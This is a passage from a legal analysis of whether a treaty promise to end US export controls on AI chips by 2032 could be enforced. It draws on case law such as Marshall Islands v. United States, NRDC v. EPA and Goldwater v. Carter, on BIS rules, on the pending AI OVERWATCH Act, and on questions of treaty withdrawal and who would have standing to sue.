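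McKeown also looked at what senators had expected. During the ratification debate in 1969, J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, assured his colleagues that nobody could enforce the treaty against the United States. Another senator asked whether he proposed to treat it as a "scrap of paper" if necessary, and Fulbright conceded that he did. McKeown noted that Fulbright had misstated the treaty's status under the Supremacy Clause, but she still counted the exchange as strong evidence that the article was non-self-executing. The partner in an AI agreement should therefore follow the Senate debate and not only read the final resolution, because a committee chairman's careless reassurance could be quoted against it decades later.

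The second ground was that a court could not redress the injury. McKeown reasoned that courts have no power to repair the breach of a non-self-executing provision, and she did not adopt White's point about the absent nuclear powers. This ground therefore depends entirely on the first and would not apply to a self-executing clause.

The third was the political question doctrine. Courts apply six factors from *Baker v. Carr*, a 1962 Supreme Court case, and any one can be enough to bar a case. McKeown relied mainly on two: the Constitution gives decisions about negotiating with foreign countries to the political branches, and judges had no workable standard for deciding the case. The Marshall Islands replied that courts often decide whether employers and unions have bargained in good faith. McKeown answered that a judge would also have to decide which disarmament measures are effective, what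 counts as the end of an arms race, and how soon "an early date" is.

### Would a bare declaration fare better?

While the appeal was pending, Davis (2016) predicted in *Promise Despite Overreach in Marshall Islands v. United States* that the Marshall Islands would lose, but argued that a more modest suit might succeed. In her view, the country's great mistake was to ask for an order. The Declaratory Judgment Act allows a federal court to declare the parties' rights "whether or not further relief is or could be sought". A treaty partner with a concrete injury could therefore ask only for a declaration that the United States was in breach, and leave the executive to decide how to respond.

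Davis gave three reasons why this might work. First, the Act treats a declaration as a final judgment, so it should count as redress. Second, judges ordinarily interpret treaties, and in 2012 the Supreme Court described the political question doctrine as a "narrow exception" to their duty to decide cases. Third, *Medellín* limits the *enforcement* of non-self-executing treaties, and a court that issues a declaration only interprets the treaty.

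McKeown answers most of this in a footnote. The Act creates no new rights, and a court can use it only if the plaintiff already has a right that courts can remedy. A non-self-executing treaty gives the plaintiff no such right. Davis had pointed out that a Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind federal judges in Washington, D.C., where she expected most future suits. But McKeown quoted a 2010 decision by the D.C. Circuit, whose rulings do bind those judges. In it, the court said that the political question doctrine applies to challenges to foreign policy "regardless of how they are styled".

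The argument is much stronger if the treaty provision is self-executing, and Davis acknowledged that her proposal might work only for such treaties. A judge who would hesitate to order BIS to release advanced chips to a rival power might still declare that the licence requirement had ended. The treaty partner could then show an arbitrator or Congress that an American court had found the United States in breach. However, under the Act courts "may" grant declarations, so a cautious judge could decline.

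### How the model clause compares with Article VI

The model clause has some of the same weaknesses. It names no official and no court, belongs to a bargain about national security, and depends on later action by the executive. McKeown noted that a call for executive action, like a call for legislation, can make a provision non-self-executing. An exporter therefore could not win merely by showing that BIS had the power to lift the controls without Congress.

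In other respects the clause is much stronger. It uses "shall", and McKeown counted the lack of such mandatory words against Article VI. A court can tell without special expertise whether 1 January 2032 has passed and whether BIS still requires a licence. The United States can also end its own export controls without anyone else's cooperation, so White's main objection would not apply. A buyer whom BIS has refused a specific shipment has a more definite injury than a country worried about nuclear war.

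These differences also weaken the political question objection, because a judge would be reviewing an agency's licensing rule rather than conducting diplomacy. In *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986), the Supreme Court decided whether a statute required the Secretary of Commerce to certify that Japan was undermining international whaling limits. The Court ruled for the government but held that judges cannot refuse to interpret a statute just because the answer has "significant political overtones". The Marshall Islands relied on that passage. The case would help an exporter most if Congress had put the model clause into a statute. If the clause were only in a treaty, the exporter would have to persuade the court that it has the same duty to interpret the treaty.

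The government could also cite a footnote in which McKeown quoted Vázquez's suggestion that some treaties may be too sensitive for courts to enforce even if they are precise, such as an arms control agreement that required the United States to dismantle weapons. The footnote was not part of her holding, and Vázquez offered the idea only as a possibility. An exporter would reply that selling chips is commerce. The government would answer that the chips have military uses, which is why it restricts them.

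A promise to *negotiate* an end to the restrictions would be no more enforceable than Article VI. If the United States attended every meeting on Finke's relaxation conditions and rejected every draft, no American judge would order it to negotiate more seriously. A partner that wants an enforceable promise should insist on a default outcome, such as a date on which the chip controls end unless the members agree otherwise.

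### Paraguay, Germany and the International Court of Justice

Foreign governments very rarely sue the United States in American courts over a treaty. McKeown cited research finding that they "rarely if ever tried". The Marshall Islands had argued that its suit followed an old tradition, because the Supreme Court decided 19 cases between 1789 and 1838 in which the US government was a party and somebody relied on a treaty. Those cases show that early judges were willing to apply treaties against the government, but not that foreign states brought the suits.

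Two suits in the 1990s failed. Paraguay sued Virginia officials in 1996 over the treatment of Angel Breard, separately from Breard's own case. In 1998 the U.S. Supreme Court found that the consular convention did not clearly give a foreign nation a right to sue in American courts to overturn a conviction. It also said that the Eleventh Amendment generally bars foreign states from suing a US state that has not consented. Paraguay's consul general had also sued under a civil rights statute, but the Court held that the statute protects a "person within the jurisdiction" of the United States, and that neither Paraguay nor a consul acting on its behalf qualifies.

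In March 1999, Germany tried to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. Less than two hours before the scheduled execution, it sued Arizona and the United States in the U.S. Supreme Court, relying on an order the ICJ had issued that day. The Court declined to hear the case, *Federal Republic of Germany v. United States* (1999). It noted that the United States did not appear to have waived its sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent. It also doubted that its power to hear cases affecting ambassadors and consuls covered a suit about an ordinary citizen. Germany's later written case at the ICJ had a section headed "Impossibility of suits by foreign governments".

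The Eleventh Amendment would not protect BIS, because it is a federal agency, but sovereign immunity might. The Court wrote both rulings very quickly, and in Germany's case it said only that the government "appears" to be immune. The Ninth Circuit did not rely on immunity in 2017. A treaty partner should still ask Congress to settle the point in advance by waiving immunity and naming treaty parties among those who may sue.

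The Marshall Islands also filed cases at the ICJ against all nine nuclear-armed states. Davis explains that only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, so the case against the United States could not begin without American consent. The ICJ dismissed the cases it did hear. CSIS's *Are We Fighting Yet?* describes how the case against Britain failed on the court president's tie-breaking vote, because the Marshall Islands had not shown that Britain was aware of a dispute between them. The ICJ discounted a statement the Marshall Islands had made at a meeting Britain attended, because it did not specify the breach and the legal duty. If BIS misses the 2032 date, the partner should therefore complain to Washington in writing and cite the clause before going to any tribunal.

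### The ozone case

The model clause requires certificates, which an international body like the one Finke proposes will probably issue years after the Senate has voted. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) is the closest precedent on whether such a later decision counts as US law.

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. One of these is methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil. The parties agreed in 1997 that developed countries would stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for whatever amount the parties "decide to permit" for critical uses. Congress wrote the arrangement into the Clean Air Act, which allows the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to exempt critical uses "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol".

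The parties deadlocked over the exemptions for 2005 and had to call an extraordinary meeting in March 2004. There they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for critical uses, of which no more than 7,659 could be newly produced or imported. They also agreed that each country should authorise new production only if its existing stocks were insufficient. The EPA then authorised the full 7,659 tonnes, although American stocks seem to have been at least as large as the whole allowance for critical uses. It also let other users draw on the stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the EPA had acted unlawfully by violating the parties' decisions.

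The D.C. Circuit at first dismissed the case for lack of standing. On rehearing it accepted that the extra ultraviolet radiation would probably give two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members skin cancer, and it went on to decide whether the parties' decisions were law. Judge Raymond Randolph held that they were not, for these reasons:

1. If the decisions were law, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, or else allowed other governments and US diplomats to amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. Either would raise serious constitutional problems.
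2. Judges should avoid such problems if they can reasonably read the statute and the treaty another way. Randolph found it much more plausible that Congress had accepted an "ongoing international political commitment".
3. Nothing in the Protocol suggests that the parties' later decisions bind domestic courts.
4. The decisions do not interpret the Protocol, because it contains no details about critical uses for them to interpret. They fill gaps. The Protocol contains only an "agreement to agree", which courts do not usually enforce even in an ordinary contract.
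5. The other parties met again after the EPA had issued its rule, and they neither criticised the United States nor used the Protocol's procedure for non-compliance.

Randolph imagined that the Senate had approved a treaty with Germany and France to conserve fossil fuel, and that the three governments later agreed to a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. He argued that nobody would think American drivers were then breaking the law at 50. The example is persuasive but a little unfair to NRDC, because it includes no statute like the one in the real case, where Congress had told the EPA to act consistently with the Protocol.

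Randolph's description of the decisions as political also drew an objection from a lawyer who had served on the US delegation in 2003 and 2004. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) argues that the decisions could bind the United States internationally even if American courts could not enforce them. The lawyer had never heard anyone suggest that the parties' decisions would entirely lack legal force, and noted that the EPA had called only some of them, such as the guidelines on exemptions, politically binding. This matters to a treaty partner, because it would have no claim to take to arbitration if the certificate were merely political. The treaty should therefore provide that the certificate binds the parties.

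### An AI body's certificate

Finke's relaxation conditions would closely resemble the methyl bromide decisions, because the members would settle them only after ratification. Unless Congress approved the conditions, a court following Randolph would call the arrangement an agreement to agree and refuse to enforce them, even if the American delegate had voted in favour.

The model clause has a better chance because it already contains the rule that exports to certified parties become free of restrictions on a fixed date. The certificate only determines which countries benefit. Whether that is enough depends on how much the treaty leaves to the certifying body. The body is only finding a fact if the treaty defines compliance, for example as passing two inspections in a row, but it is filling a gap in the treaty if "compliant" is left undefined.

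A middle course is possible. Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but stressed that the holding was "precise and limited". He contrasted the ozone case with one from 1975, in which terrorists attacked passengers waiting to board a plane. A treaty made airlines liable for injuries during "embarking", and the court used a later agreement among the airlines to help decide what that word covered. On this approach, an AI treaty could partly define compliance and leave the certifying body to clarify the definition. American judges could then use that body's decisions as evidence of what the treaty means.

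Edwards also left open whether a court must follow an international tribunal's ruling if the United States has promised to accept it. Two years later, *Medellín* largely settled that it need not. Drafters therefore gain little by calling the certifying body a tribunal.

Felizardo (2016), in *The Modern Treaty-Executing Power*, proposes that international bodies' decisions should become US law, with the rank of a federal statute, if they are constitutional and the body has followed its treaty's rules. An AI body's certificate could then override ECRA, at least until Congress passed a newer statute. Felizardo worries that foreign officials who help write treaties are not accountable to Americans, and this worry applies even more strongly to an organisation that makes decisions after the Senate has voted. His proposal is also hard to reconcile with *NRDC* and *Medellín*, so a treaty partner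 should not rely on it.

### How Congress shut the courts out of trade disputes

If Congress says nothing about later decisions, judges are likely to treat them as political. Congress set explicit rules for the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements. Under section 3512 of Title 19 of the U.S. Code, enacted in 1994, no provision of the agreements has effect if it is inconsistent with a US law. Only the United States may sue under the agreements, use them as a defence, or challenge a federal agency's action or inaction on the ground that it violates them.

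The federal government may sue a US state whose law breaks the agreements, but a WTO panel's ruling does not bind the court, and the judge is not allowed to defer to it. The government therefore has to prove the violation again.

If Congress approved an AI agreement on the same terms, an exporter could not sue BIS for ignoring a certificate, or use the certificate as a defence if prosecuted for shipping without a licence. This is a real possibility because the bar on private claims and defences has become standard in trade legislation. Congress repeated it in the later statute for the trade agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic. A foreign negotiator should check the draft implementing bill for this bar, which could undo a carefully worded treaty promise.

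The bar also covered the textile agreement, and the United States still ended those quotas on time, so the bar does not mean that it will break a promise to end AI restrictions. But if it had kept the textile quotas past the deadline, the other governments could have used the WTO's own procedures and authorised retaliation, and an AI agreement might offer no such remedy.

### Giving a certificate legal effect in advance

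Congress can also do the opposite, as it did in the ozone legislation. The Protocol distinguishes ordinary decisions from "adjustments", which the parties can use to tighten the phase-out schedules without a formal amendment and a new round of ratification. When Congress wrote the Protocol into the Clean Air Act, it defined the Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". NRDC lost partly because both sides agreed that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments.

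Congress was more cautious with methyl bromide itself, telling the EPA to follow the phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and nothing more stringent. If the parties later shortened the schedule, the EPA could not use this provision to follow them. A statute for an AI agreement could similarly accept future decisions or only the terms in force on a set date. Only a statute that accepted future decisions would help a partner whose certificate did not yet exist.

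The statute would have to mention certificates expressly, because a general instruction to act consistently with the treaty did not help NRDC. It might read:

> When the governing body certifies a country as compliant, the licence requirement for exports of AI chips to that country shall end 60 days later, unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that the body did not follow the treaty's procedure.

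Like the model clause, this text is invented. It would apply from 2032. The 60 days give Congress time to pass a new statute if it objects, as would the waiting period that Justice Stevens suggested for ICJ judgments.

Opponents would argue that this is unconstitutional. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Congress may let federal agencies fill in the details of a statute, but the President supervises those agencies and the Senate confirms their leaders. Neither would control an international body. Opponents would say that if such a body's vote can end an American export control, foreign officials are repealing US law. Randolph interpreted the Clean Air Act to avoid this concern, but he did not decide whether it was correct. He also did not have to decide whether Congress could accept future adjustments in advance.

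The best reply is that Congress would be making the law itself and only making its application depend on an event. The Supreme Court accepted such an arrangement in 1813, in a case about the cargo of the brig *Aurora*. Congress had provided that certain restrictions on trade with Britain would revive if the President proclaimed that France had stopped interfering with American shipping and Britain did not then do the same. The precedent is useful because it involved restrictions on foreign trade, but in that case the President decided whether the event had occurred. No Supreme Court decision clearly allows Congress to give that role to an international body.

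Congress could make the statute safer from constitutional challenge by giving the Secretary of Commerce more to decide. In the wording above, the Secretary checks only whether the body followed its procedure. If the Secretary could also reject a certificate on the merits, an American official would make the final decision, which would remove most of the constitutional objection. It would also weaken the promise considerably, because BIS belongs to the Secretary's own department. A reasonable compromise would let the Secretary reject a certificate only on stated factual grounds, such as a failed inspection, and only within the 60 days. An exporter could then ask a court whether those facts existed, which is much easier for a judge to decide than whether China should get the chips.

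## What the President can lift alone and what Congress can lock in place

Under the law in force on 9 December 2026, a President could probably carry out the model clause without action by Congress. BIS wrote the main controls on AI chips as regulations, so the executive can suspend or repeal them. A control set by statute ends only if it expires under the statute's own terms, an official uses a waiver the statute allows, or Congress passes a new statute. In December 2026, Congress was close to enacting a ban on the most advanced chips.

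### What ECRA leaves to the executive

BIS gets its power from ECRA, which Congress passed in August 2018 as part of an annual defence bill. The Act lets BIS require export licences, list dangerous foreign buyers, and change its rules without the public notice and comment that most federal regulations need. It has no expiry date and mostly leaves BIS to decide which chips need a licence and who gets one.

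ECRA is stricter about technologies that officials formally identify as "emerging" or "foundational". Officials must require a licence to export these to any country under a US arms embargo, including China. Before lifting the chip controls, a President would have to check that none of them rested on this provision.

Officials can also relax a control by approving licences, without changing any rule. BIS received applications to send about 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to International Business Times' *US Approved 880,000 AI Chips For China. Pentagon-Linked Firms On List* (2026). The public learned this only because Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in ECRA to release the licence data. The committee announced the release in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release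 AI Chip License* (2026).

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS keeps lists of foreign companies that cannot receive certain American goods without a licence. At the end of September 2025, its Affiliates Rule extended these restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, including many subsidiaries BIS had never named. China objected strongly. Trump and Xi met in South Korea a month later, and the two governments reached an understanding that the United States would suspend the rule for a year and China would suspend new controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics.

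The United States carried out its side with a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation that stayed the rule from 10 November 2025. A year later BIS stayed it again, but only until 10 January 2027. The second stay, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), cites ECRA as its authority and does not mention China or any understanding. BIS issued it without considering the public comments on the original rule.

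China matched the shorter period. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry said it would suspend the controls for two more months. China had banned sales of goods with military uses to these American entities in April 2025. During the suspension, exporters still have to apply for a licence, which the ministry can grant or refuse. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing a CSIS newsletter, reports that the US Trade Representative also extended 178 exemptions from tariffs on Chinese goods, but only until 9 January. Within two days in January, each side could therefore see whether the other had renewed its concessions before deciding about its own.

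Suspending a restriction is a weaker promise than ending it, because a suspended restriction comes back automatically. If nobody at BIS acts before 10 January, the Affiliates Rule applies again. After a repeal, an official who wanted the restriction back would have to write and defend a new one. The difference is smaller in export control than elsewhere, because ECRA lets BIS issue the new rule immediately. But companies can still plan more easily after a repeal than during a two-month stay.

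The stay's date is also the only part of it that a court could enforce. The stay does not refer to a bargain with China, so a judge could not use it to hold BIS to one. The model clause has a related weakness, because on 1 January 2032 BIS could suspend the chip controls for six months and argue that the United States had ceased to restrict exports. A partner should ask for wording that requires BIS to remove the controls from its regulations.

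### The tighter chip rule of November 2026

Ten days after extending the stay, BIS imposed a new restriction on Chinese companies. A data centre anywhere in the world may now need a licence for advanced American chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips. The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November, and the public then had 60 days to comment. Data centres already serving Chinese customers on that scale got 90 days to obtain a licence.

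It also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The United States had kept its promise on the Affiliates Rule, which remained suspended, but a promise about one control does little to stop BIS from tightening another. The model clause covers exports "to parties certified as compliant". If China held a certificate and Malaysia did not, BIS could argue that it could still restrict chips going to a Malaysian data centre that served Chinese firms. A partner that wants access to computing power wherever the chips are should write that into the treaty.

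BIS did not write the rule by itself. Its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This suggests that a President who wants to keep a promise can get the necessary rule written even if BIS is unenthusiastic. It also means that BIS would offer little resistance to a President who wanted to break one.

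The same rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, but left it in the regulations for another 18 months. During that time, Morrison Foerster write, it was unclear which parts were still valid. BIS has therefore relaxed controls in at least four ways since 2025:

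| Method | Example | How the restriction can return |
|---|---|---|
| Approving licences | H200 sales to China | BIS refuses the next application |
| Announcing non-enforcement | AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | BIS changes its policy |
| Suspending a rule | Affiliates Rule | Automatically, when the suspension ends |
| Repealing a rule | Most of the AI Diffusion Rule, November 2026 | BIS issues a new rule |

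### The chip ban in the defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, and members attach other legislation to it because they expect it to pass. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the version for the 2027 financial year includes three bills on chips. The most important for the model clause is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months.

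In June, Mast offered a detailed text of the Act in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The amendment would add a section to ECRA with different rules for two classes of data-centre chip.

BIS would have to deny every licence for the most powerful chips if the buyer is in a country of concern or has a parent company headquartered in one. The threshold is a total processing performance of 21,000, compared with about 15,800 for the H200, but it is only 4,800 for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026. By 2032 manufacturers would have replaced most of the chips on sale today, so a ban that looks narrow in 2026 would cover nearly everything a data centre would want to buy.

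For less powerful AI chips, including the H200, the Act would cancel existing licences and require BIS to deny new ones until 14 days after the Commerce Department had sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The June text sets no deadline for this strategy, so the department could decide how long the temporary ban lasts by choosing when to send it. After that, BIS could approve individual sales if it gave two congressional committees 30 days' notice and certified, among other things, that the sale would not harm national security or reduce America's lead over the buyer's country in total computing capacity. It could not issue a general licence for all buyers in a country.

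The June text also forbids a licence if Congress passes a joint resolution against the sale within the 30 days. This adds little to Congress's existing power, because a joint resolution needs either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. A President who had promised the sale would presumably veto the resolution. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), the version senators from both parties introduced in April, had the waiting period but not the provision for a joint resolution.

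Neither the President nor the Commerce Secretary could waive the ban on the most powerful chips. Congress does sometimes allow waivers, as in the 2006 law that reopened nuclear trade with India. The June text comes closest to a waiver by letting BIS change the technical thresholds, starting 24 months after the strategy reached Congress. BIS could release chips from the ban by raising the thresholds, but it would first have to consult Congress, update the strategy, win a majority on an interagency committee, and find that the change did not harm national security.

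Senators cut the period from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a July news report reproduced on Senator Jim Banks's website. In the June text, the two-year period is only a wait before BIS may change the thresholds, and the ban itself has no end date. If the enacted version worked the same way, the ban would continue after 18 months until an official chose to relax it. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes the Act as extending President Trump's existing ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months, so a foreign government could easily mistake the waiting period for an end date.

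Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the December version keeps the 30-day window for Congress and also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. The other two bills could outlast the ban. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips, which a partner might regard as a restriction even after BIS stopped requiring licences. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines, which the model clause does not cover.

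None of this was law on 9 December. The House Armed Services Committee had released the final text the day before, and the House Rules Committee planned to take it up that day, according to Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. The Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a government funding measure. The Business Times expected Congress to pass the export controls within days. The President could still veto the bill, but Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defence bill for 2021.

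### What enactment would do to an earlier promise

Suppose Trump had privately assured Xi that China could keep buying H200s and could buy Blackwell chips from 2027. If the June text became law, BIS would have to cancel the H200 licences and refuse new ones until the strategy was finished. Once it was finished, the President could try to honour the H200 promise sale by sale, if officials were willing to sign the certifications, but could not lawfully honour the Blackwell promise until the ban ended or BIS raised the thresholds.

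Banks presents the Act as support for Trump's own policy, and it would change little at first under a President who already refuses to sell Blackwells. But a statutory ban would prevent a President from trading the policy away in a negotiation, as he can while it is only his own choice. A President who allowed banned sales would be in Jackson's third category, acting against the will of Congress, and could not claim exclusive power over foreign commerce.

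If Congress enacted the ban in December 2026 and the Senate approved the model clause in an Article II treaty in 2027, the clause would be the newer law. If the treaty were self-executing, it could displace the ban for certified parties under the later-in-time rule, as the liquor treaty displaced part of the tariff act in *Cook*. The June text does not mention treaties, so it gives courts no guidance on how to handle one. Courts have rarely let a newer treaty defeat a statute, so the partner should still ask Congress to amend the ban by name.

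### Canadian potatoes and Iranian claims

A President might hope to get the same benefit from an executive agreement signed after the ban. The leading case against this concerns a November 1948 agreement between the State Department and Canada, which let Canadian seed potatoes into the United States if importers promised not to sell them for eating. The agreement was meant to protect American farmers' prices. Congress had already authorized the President to restrict farm imports for that purpose after an investigation by the Tariff Commission, but the State Department had skipped the investigation.

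Guy W. Capps, Inc. imported potatoes under such a promise and sold them to a grocery chain. The government sued for damages, but the Fourth Circuit ruled for the company in *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953). Chief Judge John Parker held that the agreement was void because Congress had not authorised it and it conflicted with the procedure Congress had set. He reasoned that the power to regulate foreign commerce did not belong to the presidency. The statute prevailed even though Congress had re-enacted it that July, before the agreement was made.

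The Supreme Court affirmed the result in 1955 on the narrower ground that the government had not proved a breach of contract. It did not decide whether the agreement was valid, so *Capps* has only the authority of an appeals court decision on that question. Some scholars have suggested that an executive agreement could prevail over a statute if it rested on a power that belongs to the President alone, such as recognising foreign governments. Chip exports would fit that theory poorly because they are plainly foreign commerce, like the potatoes in *Capps*. The State Department's procedures also require that an agreement made on the President's constitutional authority not be inconsistent with legislation.

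Defenders of a broader presidential power usually cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free the American hostages in Tehran, President Carter had agreed in January 1981 to end lawsuits in American courts against Iran and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, was owed more than $3 million for work on a planned Iranian nuclear power station. It had obtained court orders freezing Iranian bank assets to cover the debt. The arrangement cancelled those orders and suspended its lawsuit.

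The Supreme Court upheld both measures, for different reasons. An emergency powers statute expressly allowed the President to cancel the freezing orders and transfer the assets. No statute expressly allowed him to suspend the lawsuits, but Presidents had settled such claims for well over a century, and Congress had repeatedly accepted the practice, for example by creating a procedure in 1949 to distribute settlement money. The Court also noted that the company could take its claim to the new tribunal. It stressed that its decision was narrow and that the President had no general power to settle claims.

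An executive promise to sell banned chips would have none of this support. Presidents have no comparable tradition of permitting exports that Congress has forbidden, and it would be hard to argue that a Congress that had just voted for a ban had accepted such sales. *Dames & Moore* is more useful when BIS wrote the control itself, because ECRA already gives the executive the power to act. But then the President needs only a BIS rule, and an executive agreement would add little except a duty to the other government under international law.

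### Leaving the treaty before the date

A President who disliked the model clause could withdraw the United States from the treaty without waiting for Congress to override the clause. Withdrawal would end the international obligation and, if the clause was self-executing, would also end the clause's force in domestic law.

In December 1978 President Carter announced that the United States would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. The treaty allowed either side to leave on a year's notice, but neither the treaty nor the Constitution says who can give that notice for the United States. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress argued that Carter needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority in both houses. A trial judge agreed with them, but the D.C. Circuit reversed the ruling.

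The Supreme Court ordered the case, *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), dismissed, but no majority agreed on why. Four justices thought it raised a political question. Justice Lewis Powell disagreed but thought the case premature, because Congress as a whole had not formally opposed the President. Justice William Brennan would have ruled for Carter because he considered ending the treaty part of the President's power to recognise the government in Beijing. Two others wanted to hear full argument, and Justice Thurgood Marshall gave no reasons.

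Presidents have treated the outcome as permission to withdraw from treaties on their own. When George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, 32 members of the House sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case. Section 313 of the Fourth Restatement now describes withdrawal by the President as established practice when the treaty or international law allows it.

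Critics of this practice argue that if the President needs the Senate to make a treaty, the President should need Congress or the Senate to unmake one. This argument is especially persuasive for a self-executing treaty, because the President would be removing part of "the supreme Law of the Land" alone. Defenders compare withdrawal to dismissing a cabinet secretary, which the President can generally do alone even though the appointment required the Senate's consent. They add that a country may need to leave a treaty quickly if its partner is cheating. That matters for an AI agreement, where a few months of secret training could be important, but it is not a reason to let a President leave just to avoid a promise.

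Congress has tried to limit presidential withdrawals from treaties. In 2019 it required the government to notify Congress at least 120 days before announcing any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days. That September, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the President alone has the power to withdraw and that the requirement was therefore unconstitutional. Its opinion guides executive officials but does not bind courts.

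A 2023 statute goes further. It forbids the President to withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding treaty, without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress, and it bars spending money on an unauthorised withdrawal. No court is known to have ruled on it. The statute would be unconstitutional under the Justice Department's reasoning, but it would answer Powell's objection in *Goldwater* that Congress had not taken a position, and it would put an unauthorised withdrawal in Jackson's third category. A similar statute for an AI treaty would be worth having, although somebody with standing would still have to sue, and the courts might still refuse to decide the merits, as at least four justices would have done in 1979.

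Without such protection, a President could probably escape the model clause. Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal, so a President who gave notice by the end of August 2031 could take the United States out of the treaty before the promise fell due on 1 January. If the President gave notice in October, the controls would have to end on time, but BIS could restore them in February, once the withdrawal took effect.

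Finke's requirement of extraordinary circumstances would not help much. Arms control treaties normally let each country judge for itself whether circumstances are extraordinary, and Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because other states might acquire long-range missiles, not because Russia had broken it. A President in 2031 could point to progress in Chinese AI. The treaty partner might call this a pretext, but it would have to make that case to an arbitrator, since an American judge would be very unlikely to review the decision.

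Leaving out the withdrawal clause would make withdrawal harder to justify internationally. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty with no such clause generally cannot withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, it must give 12 months' notice. But few governments would accept permanent limits on AI with no way to withdraw, and the partner would probably want that option for itself.

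A better solution is to let the duty survive withdrawal. Investment treaties often protect existing investments for ten years or more after one side leaves. An AI treaty could similarly require the United States to still lift its chip controls in 2032 for any party that had complied until the date of an American withdrawal notice. Without such a clause, a party could observe the limits for almost five years and receive nothing. Article 70 of the convention preserves rights that a party has already acquired by performing the treaty, but the United States would argue that a right to buy chips in 2032 did not yet exist in 2031.

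Congress can also protect the promise from withdrawal by having the implementing statute itself end the licence requirement in 2032 and forbid BIS to impose another. The President would not repeal that statute by leaving the treaty. The drafters would have to avoid wording that is common in trade legislation. Much of the statute that implemented NAFTA, for example, was written to stop applying to a country once that country left the agreement. Similar wording here would let the President end the statute's effect by withdrawing.

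## Companies, legislators and states as plaintiffs

Even if Congress protects the promise from withdrawal, a court can enforce it only if someone is able to sue. Suppose that 1 January 2032 has passed, BIS still requires a licence for AI chips sold to certified parties, and Congress has passed no conflicting statute. Suppose also that the model clause is self-executing, which gives plaintiffs the best case they could have under the treaty alone. Most would still lose before a judge decided whether the United States had broken its promise. Legislators and US states would probably lack standing. Companies would usually have standing, but Congress has barred the usual way of suing BIS.

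### A chip maker with a lost sale

An American chip maker such as Nvidia should have little trouble with standing. If it has a customer in a certified country and BIS refuses the licence, it loses money because of BIS, and a court order could let the sale go ahead. The company should apply for the licence first, because otherwise the government could say that BIS might have approved it. It should also be ready to show that the customer still wants the chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged Chinese companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. If they did so again in 2032, an American court order might not restore the sale.

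Standing shows only that the company has something at stake. The company also needs a cause of action, or legal right to sue. It could look for one in the treaty, in the courts' traditional power to stop officials from breaking the law, or in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that plaintiffs normally use to sue federal agencies.

The treaty is unlikely to give private companies a right to sue. The model clause binds the United States and benefits "parties certified as compliant", but it does not mention exporters or lawsuits. Under the presumption that Chief Justice Roberts cited in *Medellín*, a court would read that silence as creating no such right.

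Judges were once more willing to let private plaintiffs enforce treaties. In 1924 a Japanese pawnbroker named Asakura defeated a Seattle ordinance that denied pawnbrokers' licences to foreigners, because a 1911 treaty let Japanese citizens carry on a trade on the same terms as Americans. The Supreme Court enforced the treaty without asking whether it gave him a right to sue. According to the Federal Judicial Center, such cases became harder for private plaintiffs to bring over the second half of the twentieth century. Asakura was also suing a city, which is an easier opponent than a federal agency responsible for national security.

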